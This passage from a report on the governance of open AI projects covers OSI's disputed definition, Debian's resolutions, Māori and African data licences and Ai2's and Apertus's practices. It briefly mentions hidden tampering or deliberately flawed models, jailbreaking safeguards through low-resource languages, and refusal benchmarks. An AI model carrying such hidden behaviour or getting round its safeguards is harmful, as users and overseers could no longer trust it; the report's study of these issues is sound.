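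OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition at the end of October 2024. The definition requires a developer to supply information about the training data, but not always the data itself. *Proposal Alternative* (Mahinovs, 2025) summarised this as a description of what the data was and how the developer acquired and processed it, detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the data and then the model. This is a demanding standard if applied literally, but outsiders can't check the description against the data if the developer keeps the data private.

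### Objections to the members and the count

Several people on the forum questioned the choice of systems. BLOOM and Llama 2 had licences that OSI would never accept, while Mistral, a French company, had published models under Apache 2.0. OSI replied that it wanted a variety of approaches, that the groups were studying components rather than licences, and that it had a schedule to keep. This is a reasonable defence of including BLOOM and Llama 2, but it doesn't explain why OSI left out Mistral.

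Others objected to the selection of members. A participant in *We heard you* asked who had chosen the experts and by what criteria, and thought OSI could work out from the four freedoms themselves what people needed. In *Training data access*, another asked whether OSI would accept a ban on redistribution if most of its chosen stakeholders wanted one. OSI had tried to correct an old imbalance, in which experts and activists from rich countries decided what open source meant. But involving a wider range of people doesn't by itself give them authority to change a definition others rely on, and OSI never said how much authority the groups had.

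The most damaging objection was to how the votes were added up. Members of the Llama 2 group could vote against requiring a component, and each such vote cancelled a vote in favour. Members of the other groups could only vote in favour or abstain. In September 2024 Sam Johnston, a Debian developer, recounted the votes and pointed this out. OSI conceded in *We heard you* that it should have treated the negative votes as zeros. Do Big Good had dropped the negative option after the first group because it made voting complicated, and then overlooked the difference when adding up the results. In another post in the thread, someone complained that a lawyer from Meta, who was in the group on Meta's own model, had voted against requiring data every time.

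OSI says the recount left the recommendations unchanged, but Johnston says in *The Missing Third Leg* that a proper count would have made training data a requirement. Training data's category depended on both its own votes and the average for all components, and removing the negative votes changes both.

Excluding negative votes, the four groups cast 28 votes for training data: 15 for studying a system, 6 each for using and modifying it, and 1 for sharing it. OSI promises all four freedoms, so a component that is essential for one of them should be required even if it is useless for the other three. The facilitator instead added the four columns together, which turned fairly strong agreement about studying into a middling total, a problem that no recount could fix.

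One working group member wrote that he had consistently voted to require the data for studying and modifying, and had lost. He thought the votes showed an even split, not a consensus that data was optional. But he thought arguing about the count missed the point, because OSI had made a political decision it was entitled to make. He would have preferred a separate name for models without open data. Johnston and others similarly proposed one label for models that come with their data and a lesser one for those that don't.

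More broadly, Johnston accuses OSI of having decided in advance, under the influence of corporate sponsors. His evidence is that somebody asked at the first public meeting, in January 2024, whether a detailed description of the data might be enough, and that OSI never moved from that position. This could reflect a decision made in advance, or an early guess that OSI later found no reason to change. He gives no direct evidence that a sponsor influenced the result. He also quotes OSI as saying that the working groups' results were never meant to be scientific, representative or democratic. If so, OSI should have told the members before they voted.

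OSI called the position on training data the most contentious outcome of the process. On 10 and 11 October it brought 18 experts to Paris to discuss how developers should design and license datasets. The definition was then less than three weeks from release, and OSI had made the workshop's paper independent of it, so the experts could offer advice but not change its rule on training data.

The arguments continued after the release. BigDATAwire (2024) quoted a supporter who feared that a "pristine" standard that no model builder would meet could backfire. It also quoted Luca Antiga, the technology chief of Lightning AI, who wished OSI had required training data to be open. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, argued that OSI had acted too soon, when there were so few systems to examine that it was bound to treat whatever the first companies had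 done as legitimate. The Conservancy also thought OSI had shut out users and the people whose work developers train on. Slashdot's *New 'Open Source AI Definition' Criticized for Not Opening Training Data* reported that opponents had started a petition to keep the older software definition as the only one unless there was clear community consensus for a change.

### How a Debian resolution works

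Debian's developers can overrule almost anyone in the project by passing a general resolution. One developer proposes a text, and five others must second it before formal discussion begins. During the discussion, which lasts two to three weeks, anyone can propose a rival option, which also needs seconds. Seconding an option only helps put it on the ballot. In 2026, for example, Debian developer Russ Allbery seconded both an option that accepted AI-assisted work and one that barred AI output.

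Developers then have two weeks to rank the options, including "none of the above", in a secret ballot. An option must pass two tests to stay in the running. First, enough people must prefer it to "none of the above". With $n$ developers, the minimum is

$$3 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}$$

which comes to 48.5 for the 1,045 developers in 2026, so 49 people were enough. Second, more people must prefer the option to "none of the above" than the reverse. For a change to Debian's Social Contract, its basic promises to users, the ratio must be at least three to one.

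Debian then compares the surviving options two at a time. An option that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Debian drops the weakest majority, much as Open Assistant's software did when it merged rankings.

### The 2025 proposal on models

The main section of Debian's archive may contain only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, from which OSI derived its original definition of open source. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had been a member of OSI's Llama 2 group, disagreed with the resulting definition. He argued that without the original training data nobody can reproduce a model, test whether a change has improved it, or maintain it if the company behind it closes.

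In February 2025 Zhou circulated a draft resolution for Debian in *need your help on the AI-DFSG general resolution prepration*. He asked whether the options were clear enough for people who didn't know how developers make AI, and what practical effect a vote would have. In April he formally proposed a single option, under which a model with a free licence but without its training data or training program would fail the guidelines and could not enter Debian's main section (*General Resolution*, 2025). Eight developers seconded it, and discussion opened on 21 April.

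Allbery made the fullest case for requiring data in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). He accepted that people can make some changes with the weights alone, but thought source code should also let them see how a program was made. He also worried about hidden tampering, such as a company training a model to praise its own products, which would be much harder to find and remove without the data. His third reason was that developers should ask artists for permission before training a language model on their work to produce similar work.

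Hartman (2025), in *Proposal Alternative*, disagreed, arguing that training is so expensive that people modifying a model would start from its weights even if they had the data. He proposed accepting a model if Debian's users could modify it in practice, for example by fine-tuning it, and if its makers weren't withholding a better way to modify it. He thought this would reward projects that published their fine-tuning data even when the base model's training data was unavailable.

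For most changes, Hartman is probably right that the weights are enough. But the experiments with filtered biology data, in which EleutherAI took part, support Allbery's claim that some changes need more than the weights, since that kind of filtering requires control of the data. The data is also useful to people who only want to inspect it and can't afford to train anything.

Thorsten Glaser went further than Zhou. His *Counter-Proposal* would require every work used in training to have a free licence and be open to inspection, and it would have to be possible to rebuild an effectively identical model using only Debian's own tools. He also treated a model's output as derived from its training data, so a program written with help from a non-free model could not enter the main section either. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a comment on the news site LWN, called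 this part hugely impractical because many outside projects already accepted code written with such tools. Mahinovs suggested the much simpler option of having Debian endorse OSI's definition.

Even people who had read Zhou's text closely disagreed about what it required. According to geofft, Ian Jackson thought it obvious that the training data would have to be in Debian's main section and therefore have a free licence. Stefano Zacchiroli, another developer, had asked in response to the earlier draft where Debian would put such large datasets, and whether it could point to a copy elsewhere. Zhou's text also didn't settle what to do with data that anyone can read but nobody may redistribute.

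### Why Zhou withdrew it

The debate on language models had drawn attention away from software that Debian already distributed. Hartman mentioned the game GNU Backgammon and Tesseract, which reads text in scanned pages. Both contain trained models, so a strict rule could have affected them. In *General Resolution*, Bícha (2025) wrote that he couldn't tell whether the proposal covered existing packages or when it would take effect. He urged Zhou to withdraw it and try again later.

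On 5 May Zhou still leaned towards a vote. He said the discussion had begun seven years earlier, that he had announced his plans widely, and that if nobody had written a good alternative, perhaps it was hard to write one. But Hartman proposed his option only that day, and it never got enough seconders. Mollier, in a reply to *Counter-Proposal*, noted that the February discussion on Debian's main development list had drawn few contributions.

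Three days later Zhou withdrew the proposal and explained why in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025). He said people with other views had not had enough time to prepare their own options, and a vote without those options would have been less convincing. Developers also didn't know what they would be voting for in practice. Zhou planned to search the whole archive for files that might be models and have people check them. He also wanted to build a small model with a hidden flaw and ask people to repair it if they considered weights a sufficient source. He thought this work might take a couple of months.

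Hartman withdrew his own text the same day to make an accidental vote less likely. He apologised to Zhou, who had spent months preparing, because "the rest of us are not ready". Zhou had withdrawn his option on the condition that it would return if a rival suddenly gained enough seconders. A participant named Branden objected that Debian's constitution didn't seem to provide for conditional withdrawals and that the official running the vote might have to rule on the matter. He advised Zhou to withdraw unconditionally, and expected the resolution to lapse because at least one other option had already been withdrawn.

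After the withdrawal, Debian had no project-wide rule, and its archive managers continued to judge models case by case. Six months later, Pappacoda (2025) said in a talk, *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, that language models were too large for Debian to retrain. He had seconded Zhou's proposal and still wanted Debian to distribute only models that matched its values.

### The 2026 ballot on AI tools

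The next resolution covered the use of AI to write code, documentation or messages for Debian. In February, Lucas Nussbaum, a former project leader, posted a draft in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) to find out where developers stood. Glaser (2026) offered his counter-proposal again in the same discussion. The formal debate began on 23 July, with Matthias Geiger's proposed ban as the first option, and voting ran from 15 to 28 August.

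Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) had eight options. The last two columns show how many voters preferred each option to "none of the above" and how many preferred "none of the above" to that option.

| Option | Main rule | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban AI-assisted contributions in the Social Contract | 144 | 257 |
| 2 | Allow them if contributors meet conditions, and ask for disclosure | 267 | 139 |
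| 3 | Reject AI as far as practical, and require people to write their own messages | 176 | 230 |
| 4 | Accept them without endorsing AI, and ask contributors to label them | 259 | 146 |
| 5 | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI, and leave disclosure voluntary | 281 | 126 |
| 6 | Encourage people to avoid AI, but don't forbid it | 276 | 133 |
| 7 | Bar AI output, but let people use AI for research and analysis | 213 | 192 |
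| 8 | Discourage AI because of the damage to the climate | 225 | 176 |

Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) recorded 425 votes, a turnout of about 41 per cent. Option 5, which Marc Haber had proposed, beat every other option, so Debian didn't need its rule for resolving circular results. The narrowest margin was over Nussbaum's option 2, by 203 votes to 148.

Geiger's ban needed three times as many supporters as opponents because it would have changed the Social Contract, but it would have failed under an ordinary majority too. Option 7, a rule against AI output, did better. Slightly more than half of voters with a preference would have accepted it, although voters preferred Haber's text by 251 to 139. A vote on option 7 alone could therefore have adopted a rule that most voters liked less than Haber's text. Developers avoided this because they could rank several options.

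Under the winning text, contributors must understand and check what they submit, and they remain responsible for it. They must not give confidential material to outside AI services without permission, and they should discuss large automated changes with others first. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* observes that this adds no new check, since human review was already the rule, and that reviewers still can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a change. A ban would have had the same problem, and Geiger, who relied on contributors' good faith, admitted that enforcement could be difficult.

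### The minority that wanted a ban

Of the voters who ranked the ban and the winner differently, 115 (29 per cent) preferred the ban. More voters, 154 (39 per cent), preferred the climate option to the winner. These groups overlap, so we can't add them together, but they give a fair idea of the size of the opposition.

According to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, Haber regretted that contributors were leaving and thought some would have left whichever side won. He considered it too early for a final decision and wanted to revisit the matter in about two years. He also called the resolution a "mess" that should serve as a warning. Nussbaum, who had seconded Haber's option as well as proposing his own, regretted that the winning text didn't acknowledge concerns about the environment, copyright and the health of free software communities. He said Debian still had to work out how to accommodate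 "the very large minority" that had wanted to ban or discourage AI.

In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) explains why he voted against a ban even though he shared the critics' worries. He would have made language models disappear if he could. But he expected a ban to drive away newcomers and some existing developers, so he ranked options 2 and 4 first and the three most restrictive options below "none of the above". He put Haber's text in between, because it allowed AI use but ignored the concerns. He also suggested letting individual maintainers refuse AI-assisted work in their own parts of Debian, which could give the minority some of what it wanted without binding everyone else.

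### Why only one question reached a ballot

Both resolutions began with a draft in February, and Zhou's subject had been under discussion for years, so lack of time isn't a full explanation. More importantly, developers in 2026 could predict how each option would affect them, as many used AI tools or had reviewed work by people who did. To do that in 2025, they would have needed a list of affected packages, which nobody had, and some knowledge of how people train and modify models. That also made alternatives harder to write. Glaser and Hartman each offered a rival text in 2025, but Hartman's came late and never got enough seconds. In 2026 developers could choose from eight options.

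The winning text of 2026 was also easier to agree on because it left the hardest legal question open. Debian took no position on whether AI output derives from copyrighted training material, and left contributors to judge what they could justify submitting. Under the text, Debian's position may change without another resolution. A rule about models could hardly be so flexible, because somebody has to decide whether each package may enter the archive.

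Developers in 2026 also had a stronger reason to decide, because contributors were already using the tools and some said they would leave over the outcome. Zhou could postpone his vote without much harm, because the archive's managers could keep handling the few models that came up. OSI could not postpone its decision once its board had set a date. It published its definition in October 2024 despite much the same disagreement about training data, while a count was disputed and a workshop was still writing its advice.

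## Te Hiku Media, Masakhane and Aya: language communities decide on licences and content

Both sides in the OSI and Debian disputes over training data valued openness and disagreed about how much to require, but some people who build language technology for Māori or African languages doubt that openness helps their communities at all. They worry that richer companies will profit from recordings and texts that speakers gave to help the language. BigCode could let each programmer withdraw their own code, but no one person owns a language, so somebody has to decide for its speakers.

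### How Te Hiku Media gathered Māori speech

Te Hiku Media is a charity in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs jointly to five iwi (tribes) of the region. In its 2022 account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku traces its digital work to a meeting with elders and other native speakers in May 2013. Those present passed two resolutions, and the elders confirmed that Te Hiku's purpose was to pass on the Māori spoken in the area.

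By 2017 Te Hiku's staff had digitised thousands of hours of old recordings, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. Te Hiku won funding in 2018 to automate the work and built a transcription program with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

Te Hiku needed recordings of people reading known phrases to train the program. It first explained the project to elders and asked them to read at the station. It also needed children, middle-aged people and learners, so it ran a public campaign. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the resulting system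 is 92 per cent accurate on Māori and 82 per cent on speech that mixes Māori and English.

### Why Te Hiku kept the recordings

Technology companies tried to buy the rights to the data, and Te Hiku refused. In *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Gazibara quotes a Te Hiku employee who recalled that Māori children had once been beaten for speaking their language: "And now they want to sell our language back to us as a service."

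Te Hiku also declined to give the data away. It accepts that open source technology is important, but argues that most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from it. If the recordings were released, anyone could download them, but large companies have far more computers and engineers to turn them into products. Outsiders would therefore probably gain more from a release, though Māori would not necessarily lose by it. The argument is stronger if a large company's product would take users and income away from Te Hiku, because Māori speakers would then have less say over how the technology handles their language.

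Te Hiku wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku calls itself the guardian of the data, not the owner. Under the licence, people must manage the data and any tools built from it according to *tikanga* (Māori customs), and any benefit must go back to the source of the data.

Te Hiku Media's terms vary between products. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi, a transcription tool, remain the guardians of those recordings, but Te Hiku Media forbids anyone to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. When people share recordings through Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian and may use the recordings to improve its own models. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers a service for software developers, who may get access if their intentions fit Māori customs and values.

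Te Hiku decides who gets access. Trustees represent the five iwi, but *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* doesn't explain who judges a request, how long this takes or whether an applicant can appeal. Te Hiku describes the licence as a work in progress that will "evolve as we see fit". BLOOM's users can read a list of 13 forbidden uses, whereas a developer who applies to Te Hiku has to wait for a decision. But Te Hiku can enforce its decisions much more easily than BigScience can, because it still holds the recordings and can refuse access.

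A release from RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, lists four conditions for access to recordings under an arrangement involving Te Hiku. Nobody may make money from the access, the material must have been broadcast before, any reuse needs agreement, and there must be a review of whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and transcribing names no longer in use.

Others have taken up the approach. A New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. In a separate project, a researcher, Keegan, kept a synthetic Māori voice from public release and began discussing its guardianship with the three iwi of Katipa, apparently the woman whose voice it is. Keegan thought the iwi should be its guardians "rather than the university".

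### Masakhane and a dataset without a licence

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference, as an online effort to build machine translation for the continent's languages. To share credit widely, the participants listed the names on *Masakhane* (2020) in random order and made the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic, the first author to represent the whole community. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) covers about 30 languages, and its contributors include people from Google Research, South Africa's Parliament and a Nigerian college of dental technology.

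Masakhane's members have published much of their work openly, including MasakhaNEWS, a collection of news articles in 16 languages. But in a related project, Nekoto and others translated more than 5,000 sentences between English and a dialect of Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola, and didn't release them, so local developers couldn't use them either. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues explain in *The Esethu Framework* (2025) that the team lacked an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had made the data.

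### Different terms for richer countries

Standard open licences treat a student in Nairobi and a company in California alike. Koros and Ogonjo (2025), in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, consider this a problem for African dataset creators. The licence, NOODL for short, dates from 2024, and African legal and data science research groups drafted it with dataset creators. Okorie and Omino (2025) explain in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that its conditions depend on where users are and how developed their country is, and include duties to share benefits.

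There is little evidence so far that the licence is being used. CIPIT, which helped draft it, says on its page *NOODL* that Maseno University in Kenya applied it in 2025 to datasets in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. An October 2025 survey of African datasets by GIZ (2025) listed NOODL among its abbreviations but spelled it out as "Network of Open Data Licenses", which suggests that even specialists didn't know it well.

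The Esethu licence, published in February 2025, is more specific about money. Rajab and colleagues, many of them from the South African company Lelapa AI, took ideas from NOODL and Te Hiku's licence. Anyone may use the data for research under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the licensor waives for African companies. The licensor must spend all proceeds on more data in isiXhosa, a South African language, or in other African languages if the partners agree.

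Rajab and colleagues had trouble deciding which companies were African. They settled on companies registered and headquartered in an African country, and companies elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. A foreign-owned company registered and headquartered in Lagos would therefore pay nothing, but a company whose Nigerian founder had moved it to the United States and sold the largest stake to an American investor would have to pay.

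The first Esethu dataset contains 10 hours of isiXhosa from eight paid speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand it to 893 hours within a year, but their stated assumptions don't produce this. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1 per cent of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20 per cent each quarter. Total revenue over the year, as a share of the original cost, would be

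$$3 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728)\% \approx 16\%$$

At the original price per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech. The projection must rely on something else, such as many paying customers or much cheaper recording. Rajab and colleagues report no actual licence income.

Rajab and colleagues describe the framework as keeping ownership with native speakers. But in the parts of the commercial agreement they publish, one of the two contracting parties receives the money, and the dataset's makers act as its stewards. The eight speakers were paid for their work, but Rajab and colleagues don't describe any vote or consultation among isiXhosa speakers on the terms. Under these arrangements, others make decisions that are meant to benefit the language community.

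### How Aya chose its coordinators

Aya took the opposite approach to licensing. Cohere For AI, the nonprofit research arm of the AI company Cohere, organised volunteers to write questions and answers in many languages for fine-tuning chatbots. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, collected between June and December 2023. About 2 per cent are in English, compared with 42.8 per cent of Open Assistant's data. The paper reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, while its data card lists 2,007 contributors from 110, presumably because many people who registered wrote nothing.

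Six Regional Leads chose the Language Ambassadors, who recruited speakers, picked suitable sources and dealt with problems in their language. The project had 84 ambassadors over its course, all native speakers, though some languages had none. The Regional Leads were volunteers from the regions they led. Cohere For AI had invited people already active in its own projects or in other open science work. The ambassadors' authority therefore came from the organisers, not from other speakers of their languages.

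Regional leads were also spread unevenly, with one for Asia's 41 languages and two for Latin America's four. Māori and Samoan had no region because they didn't fit any of the four. The volunteers' dataset contains no Māori, but the team included the language in a larger collection made mostly by reformatting and machine-translating existing datasets. Aya therefore published Māori text under a permissive licence without needing Te Hiku's recordings or permission.

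### Review without a way to reject

Aya's guidelines called for grammatically correct pairs, each with a clear instruction and a correct answer in full sentences that no language model had written. Another volunteer could approve or disapprove of a pair and edit it. Others then rated the edit from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better).

Halfway through, the organisers introduced a score to reward quality:

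$$\text{Score} = \max(0,\ Q - 3) \times E + \frac{T_+}{T} \times C$$

Here $E$ is the number of edits a volunteer made, $Q$ is the average rating of those edits, $C$ is the number of original pairs the volunteer wrote, and $T_+/T$ is the share of positive reviews those pairs received. A volunteer with 100 edits rated 4 on average, and 50 original pairs with 80 per cent positive reviews, would score 140. If the edits averaged 3, meaning no noticeable improvement, they would add nothing to the score, which would fall to 40.

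Aya's reviewers affected a volunteer's place on the leaderboard, but they couldn't keep a bad answer out of the dataset. It includes every original pair in languages with at least 50 contributions, along with edited versions that differ enough from the originals. Open Assistant dropped messages that its reviewers scored too low.

Aya had no equivalent of Open Assistant's rules on harmful requests either. Its guidelines don't mention refusals, and its website had no way to flag toxic or dangerous content. Singh and colleagues relied on peer review and received no reports of hateful or toxic speech in eight months, but they acknowledge that reviewers may not have checked every entry. The lack of reports is also weak evidence that the data contained no such speech, because volunteers couldn't flag it on the website.

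Leaving this out matters more in a multilingual project. Singh and colleagues cite *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, which found that people can get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language with little training data. Volunteers could have discussed which requests are dangerous or offensive in their own countries. Instead, whoever trains a model on Aya's data has to decide that for all 65 languages.

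Cohere For AI released the Aya dataset under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which Singh and colleagues hoped would help researchers and developers everywhere. They don't say who chose the licence or mention a vote among the volunteers, so the organisers presumably decided. Volunteers received certificates and clothing, while professional editors who corrected translations for a test set earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour. Volunteers knew they were helping an open project, but they may still have preferred terms like Esethu's.

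### Who speaks for a language

None of these organisations can show that it represents all the speakers of a language. Te Hiku has the clearest mandate, because it belongs to five iwi and consulted their elders. But 84 per cent of the members of those iwi live outside the Far North, where it held the 2013 meeting, and Māori has many speakers from other iwi. Any of those speakers who recorded phrases for the public campaign contributed to data that an organisation of five iwi controls. Keegan's plan to give a voice to the speaker's own iwi would keep the decision closer to the people concerned, but it would be hard to apply to recordings from thousands of people.

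In Aya, a language's representation depended heavily on who volunteered. One person wrote and edited all the Zulu pairs, and another did the same for Sindhi, though both languages have millions of speakers. In each of 12 languages, five or fewer people contributed everything. About 68 per cent of registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing as fighting spread in Myanmar, and the project's ambassador for Armenian had to leave the project because of a conflict.

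Some speakers also objected to the coordinators' assumptions about which varieties were separate languages and which were dialects. The project let people label the dialect they used and decide how formal their answers should be. This works because a dataset can hold answers in both Brazilian and European Portuguese. A licence can't accommodate disagreement so easily, since one speaker may want their recordings kept private while another wants theirs public, and the recordings may be useful only together. The Carnegie Endowment, which studied Masakhane and two other African groups, found that communities often have conflicting interests in data. Neither Te Hiku's account nor the Esethu paper gives a procedure for settling such a conflict among speakers.

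### Whether restrictions slow local developers

Restrictive terms create some obstacles for the communities they are meant to protect. Te Hiku's ban on using Kaituhi to build Māori datasets makes no exception for Māori developers. They could ask for permission, but Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) warns that the organisation's small team can't answer every request about the licence, though it prioritises Indigenous communities. African companies don't pay for Esethu data, but they still have to request commercial access, and the licence says only that the licensor "may" grant it. It is hard to tell how much delay this causes, because neither organisation reports how many requests it has granted, refused or left unanswered.

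Local developers also depend on what others release. Rajab and colleagues tested their isiXhosa recordings by fine-tuning a speech model that Meta had published, which reduced the share of words it got wrong from 35.6 to 31.0 per cent. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, and the team could run it without negotiating with Meta. If Meta had kept the model closed, the team would have needed far more data and computing power.

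Aya's permissive licence lets people use its data without waiting for Cohere's permission. The ambassador for Malagasy, the language with the most contributions, planned to use the data to build voice tools for people who can't read. But even with an open licence, speakers still depend on whoever trains the models. Wolof wasn't on the original list of languages, but volunteers wrote enough to add it to the dataset. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the team still had to leave Wolof out when it trained its own model.

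## Ai2, Apertus and Marin: decisions in institutes with paid staff

When an institute pays people to build a model, its employees usually make the decisions, and outsiders can comment on the results. EleutherAI moved towards this arrangement when it became a nonprofit with staff. Ai2 in Seattle, the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, and Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, publish far more about how they build models than most companies do. But there is much more evidence that outsiders can see these projects' decisions than that outsiders have changed them.

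### How Ai2 loosened Dolma's licence

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, released the Dolma dataset in August 2023 to train its language model OLMo. Dolma had three trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopaedias. Ai2 had written its own licences for data and models, called ImpACT, and planned to use them first for OLMo. According to The Decoder, Ai2 classed Dolma as a medium-risk artefact, and researchers had to meet conditions such as giving their contact information.

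Some of the text already had its own terms. In *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc* on Hugging Face, the user hac541309 asked whether Ai2 could redistribute Wikipedia, which has copyleft licences, under ImpACT. The user also pointed out that processing an old book doesn't create a new copyright in it, and added that this wasn't an accusation of infringement. The question about Wikipedia was a good one, because the makers of a dataset can't override the terms of text they don't own.

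On 15 April 2024 Ai2 moved Dolma from the ImpACT licence to ODC-BY, an open licence for databases. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used the dataset in unexpected ways, such as working out what closed models had probably trained on, and that their feedback showed it needed a more flexible licence. People may now copy, change and share Dolma if they credit it, and put their own versions under a different licence. Those who had downloaded it under ImpACT got the new terms too.

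This is the clearest case of outsiders influencing Ai2, but the evidence is Ai2's own account, which names no critics and doesn't mention the question about Wikipedia. Ai2 may have had other reasons for the change. It had already used ODC-BY for several datasets, and the Open Source Initiative was then working on its definition of open source AI. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a participant on the Initiative's forum said Ai2 had "made a huge deal" of the change and thought OLMo would probably meet the definition.

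The feedback came from people who wanted to use Dolma, and Ai2 doesn't mention consulting people whose writing was in it. The licence change made filtering more important for those writers, because anyone could now pass their text on without ImpACT's conditions. Ai2 says its researchers removed personal information and hateful content, but concedes that their tools were imperfect. Outsiders can download Dolma and look for what the filters missed, but this doesn't give them a say in what counts as hateful.

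### How Olmo models learn to refuse

Ai2's staff taught Olmo 3, released in 2025, partly through examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed most of Ai2's recipe in its own experiments, reproduces the list of datasets. The first stage of fine-tuning used 2.1 million example conversations, of which 10,957 (about 0.5 per cent) came from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. The second stage used about 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, including 2,203 (about 1.5 per cent) from CoCoNot. Other datasets in both stages may also contain refusals. The first stage also included 7,132 examples from Open Assistant, whose volunteers had no part in planning Olmo 3.

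Ai2's staff also set a policy on refusals when they chose the tests for their safety score. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this score as an average of ten tests. One of them, WildJailbreak, averages a model's scores on harmful and harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get 50 per cent, as would one that answered everything. But six of the ten tests measure only how well a model refuses, so the overall score still favours caution.

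Ai2 published versions of Olmo 3 from several stages of training, which let other researchers see how its behaviour changed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often 12 of these versions gave unsafe answers. Olmo 3's Instruct models answer directly, while its Think models write out their reasoning first.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers on AILuminate |
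|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after learning from examples | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after learning from examples | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the example answers. Training on pairs of answers then made both kinds of model less safe, and the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers on AILuminate about twice as often as the earlier version. The Think models did worse than the Instruct ones, but they had also trained on different data, so it is unclear whether reasoning was the cause.

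This is a good example of transparency, since outsiders could not have found the reversal if Ai2 had published only the final models. It isn't evidence that those outsiders influenced the next models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model with a different network design, acknowledges that its developers have not considered what the new design means for safety.

### How website owners kept text out of Apertus

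Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. CSCS (2026) lists Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich as project leaders.

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. Dataset makers who respect these files usually follow only the version in place on the day of the crawl. Many owners began blocking AI crawlers years after others had copied their pages, so the Apertus team applied later objections to older copies. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the procedure:

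1. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large web datasets, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They fetched the robots.txt file of every site that was still online, as it stood in January 2025.
3. If a site blocked at least one AI crawler on their list, they removed its text from every crawl since 2013.

If a newspaper had blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2024, for example, the team would also have removed the newspaper's articles from 2015. The team treated an objection to one AI company as an objection to training in general. The procedure removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the text in other languages.

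Website owners could therefore influence Apertus without contacting the team, persuading a committee or even knowing the project existed. But the team treated the lack of an objection as permission, and kept text from sites whose robots.txt file it didn't have, including smaller sites outside the top million. As with BigCode's opt-out, only the person who controlled a site could opt it out, so someone who had written for another person's blog could not withdraw the article.

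The team continued this policy for Apertus 1.5, which came out in July 2026 and can also process images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, considered a stricter rule that would keep only images from sites in their robots.txt database. It would have removed about 96 per cent of MINT-1T, a large collection of images and text. They instead removed only material from sites known to object, which was about 2 per cent. The team noted that it couldn't check for objections in some image datasets because they don't record the original web page.

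Xu and colleagues built version 1.5 by training the first models further. If a site's owner first objected after January 2025, the team could exclude the site's text from the new training data, but the model might already have learned from it.

Respecting opt-outs may have made Apertus somewhat weaker. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes an industry expert who estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Another thought its reliance on public data that met copyright requirements could explain a slight gap in quality. Funding and computing power also affect quality, so the opt-outs can't account for the whole difference.

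### The Swiss AI Charter on contested topics

The Swiss AI Charter is a list of principles that the Apertus team used to train its models. Version 1.0, dated August 2025, has 11 articles on subjects such as accuracy, harm, privacy and human control. On political and moral questions, the model should avoid "taking sides too soon", acknowledge several viewpoints, and separate facts from advocacy. It may defend fundamental rights but should not take "contested partisan positions". It must refuse requests involving violence or illegal activity, even if they sound legitimate. On medicine and law, it may explain the background but not advise on a particular case. This is stricter than Open Assistant's rule of warning people and then answering.

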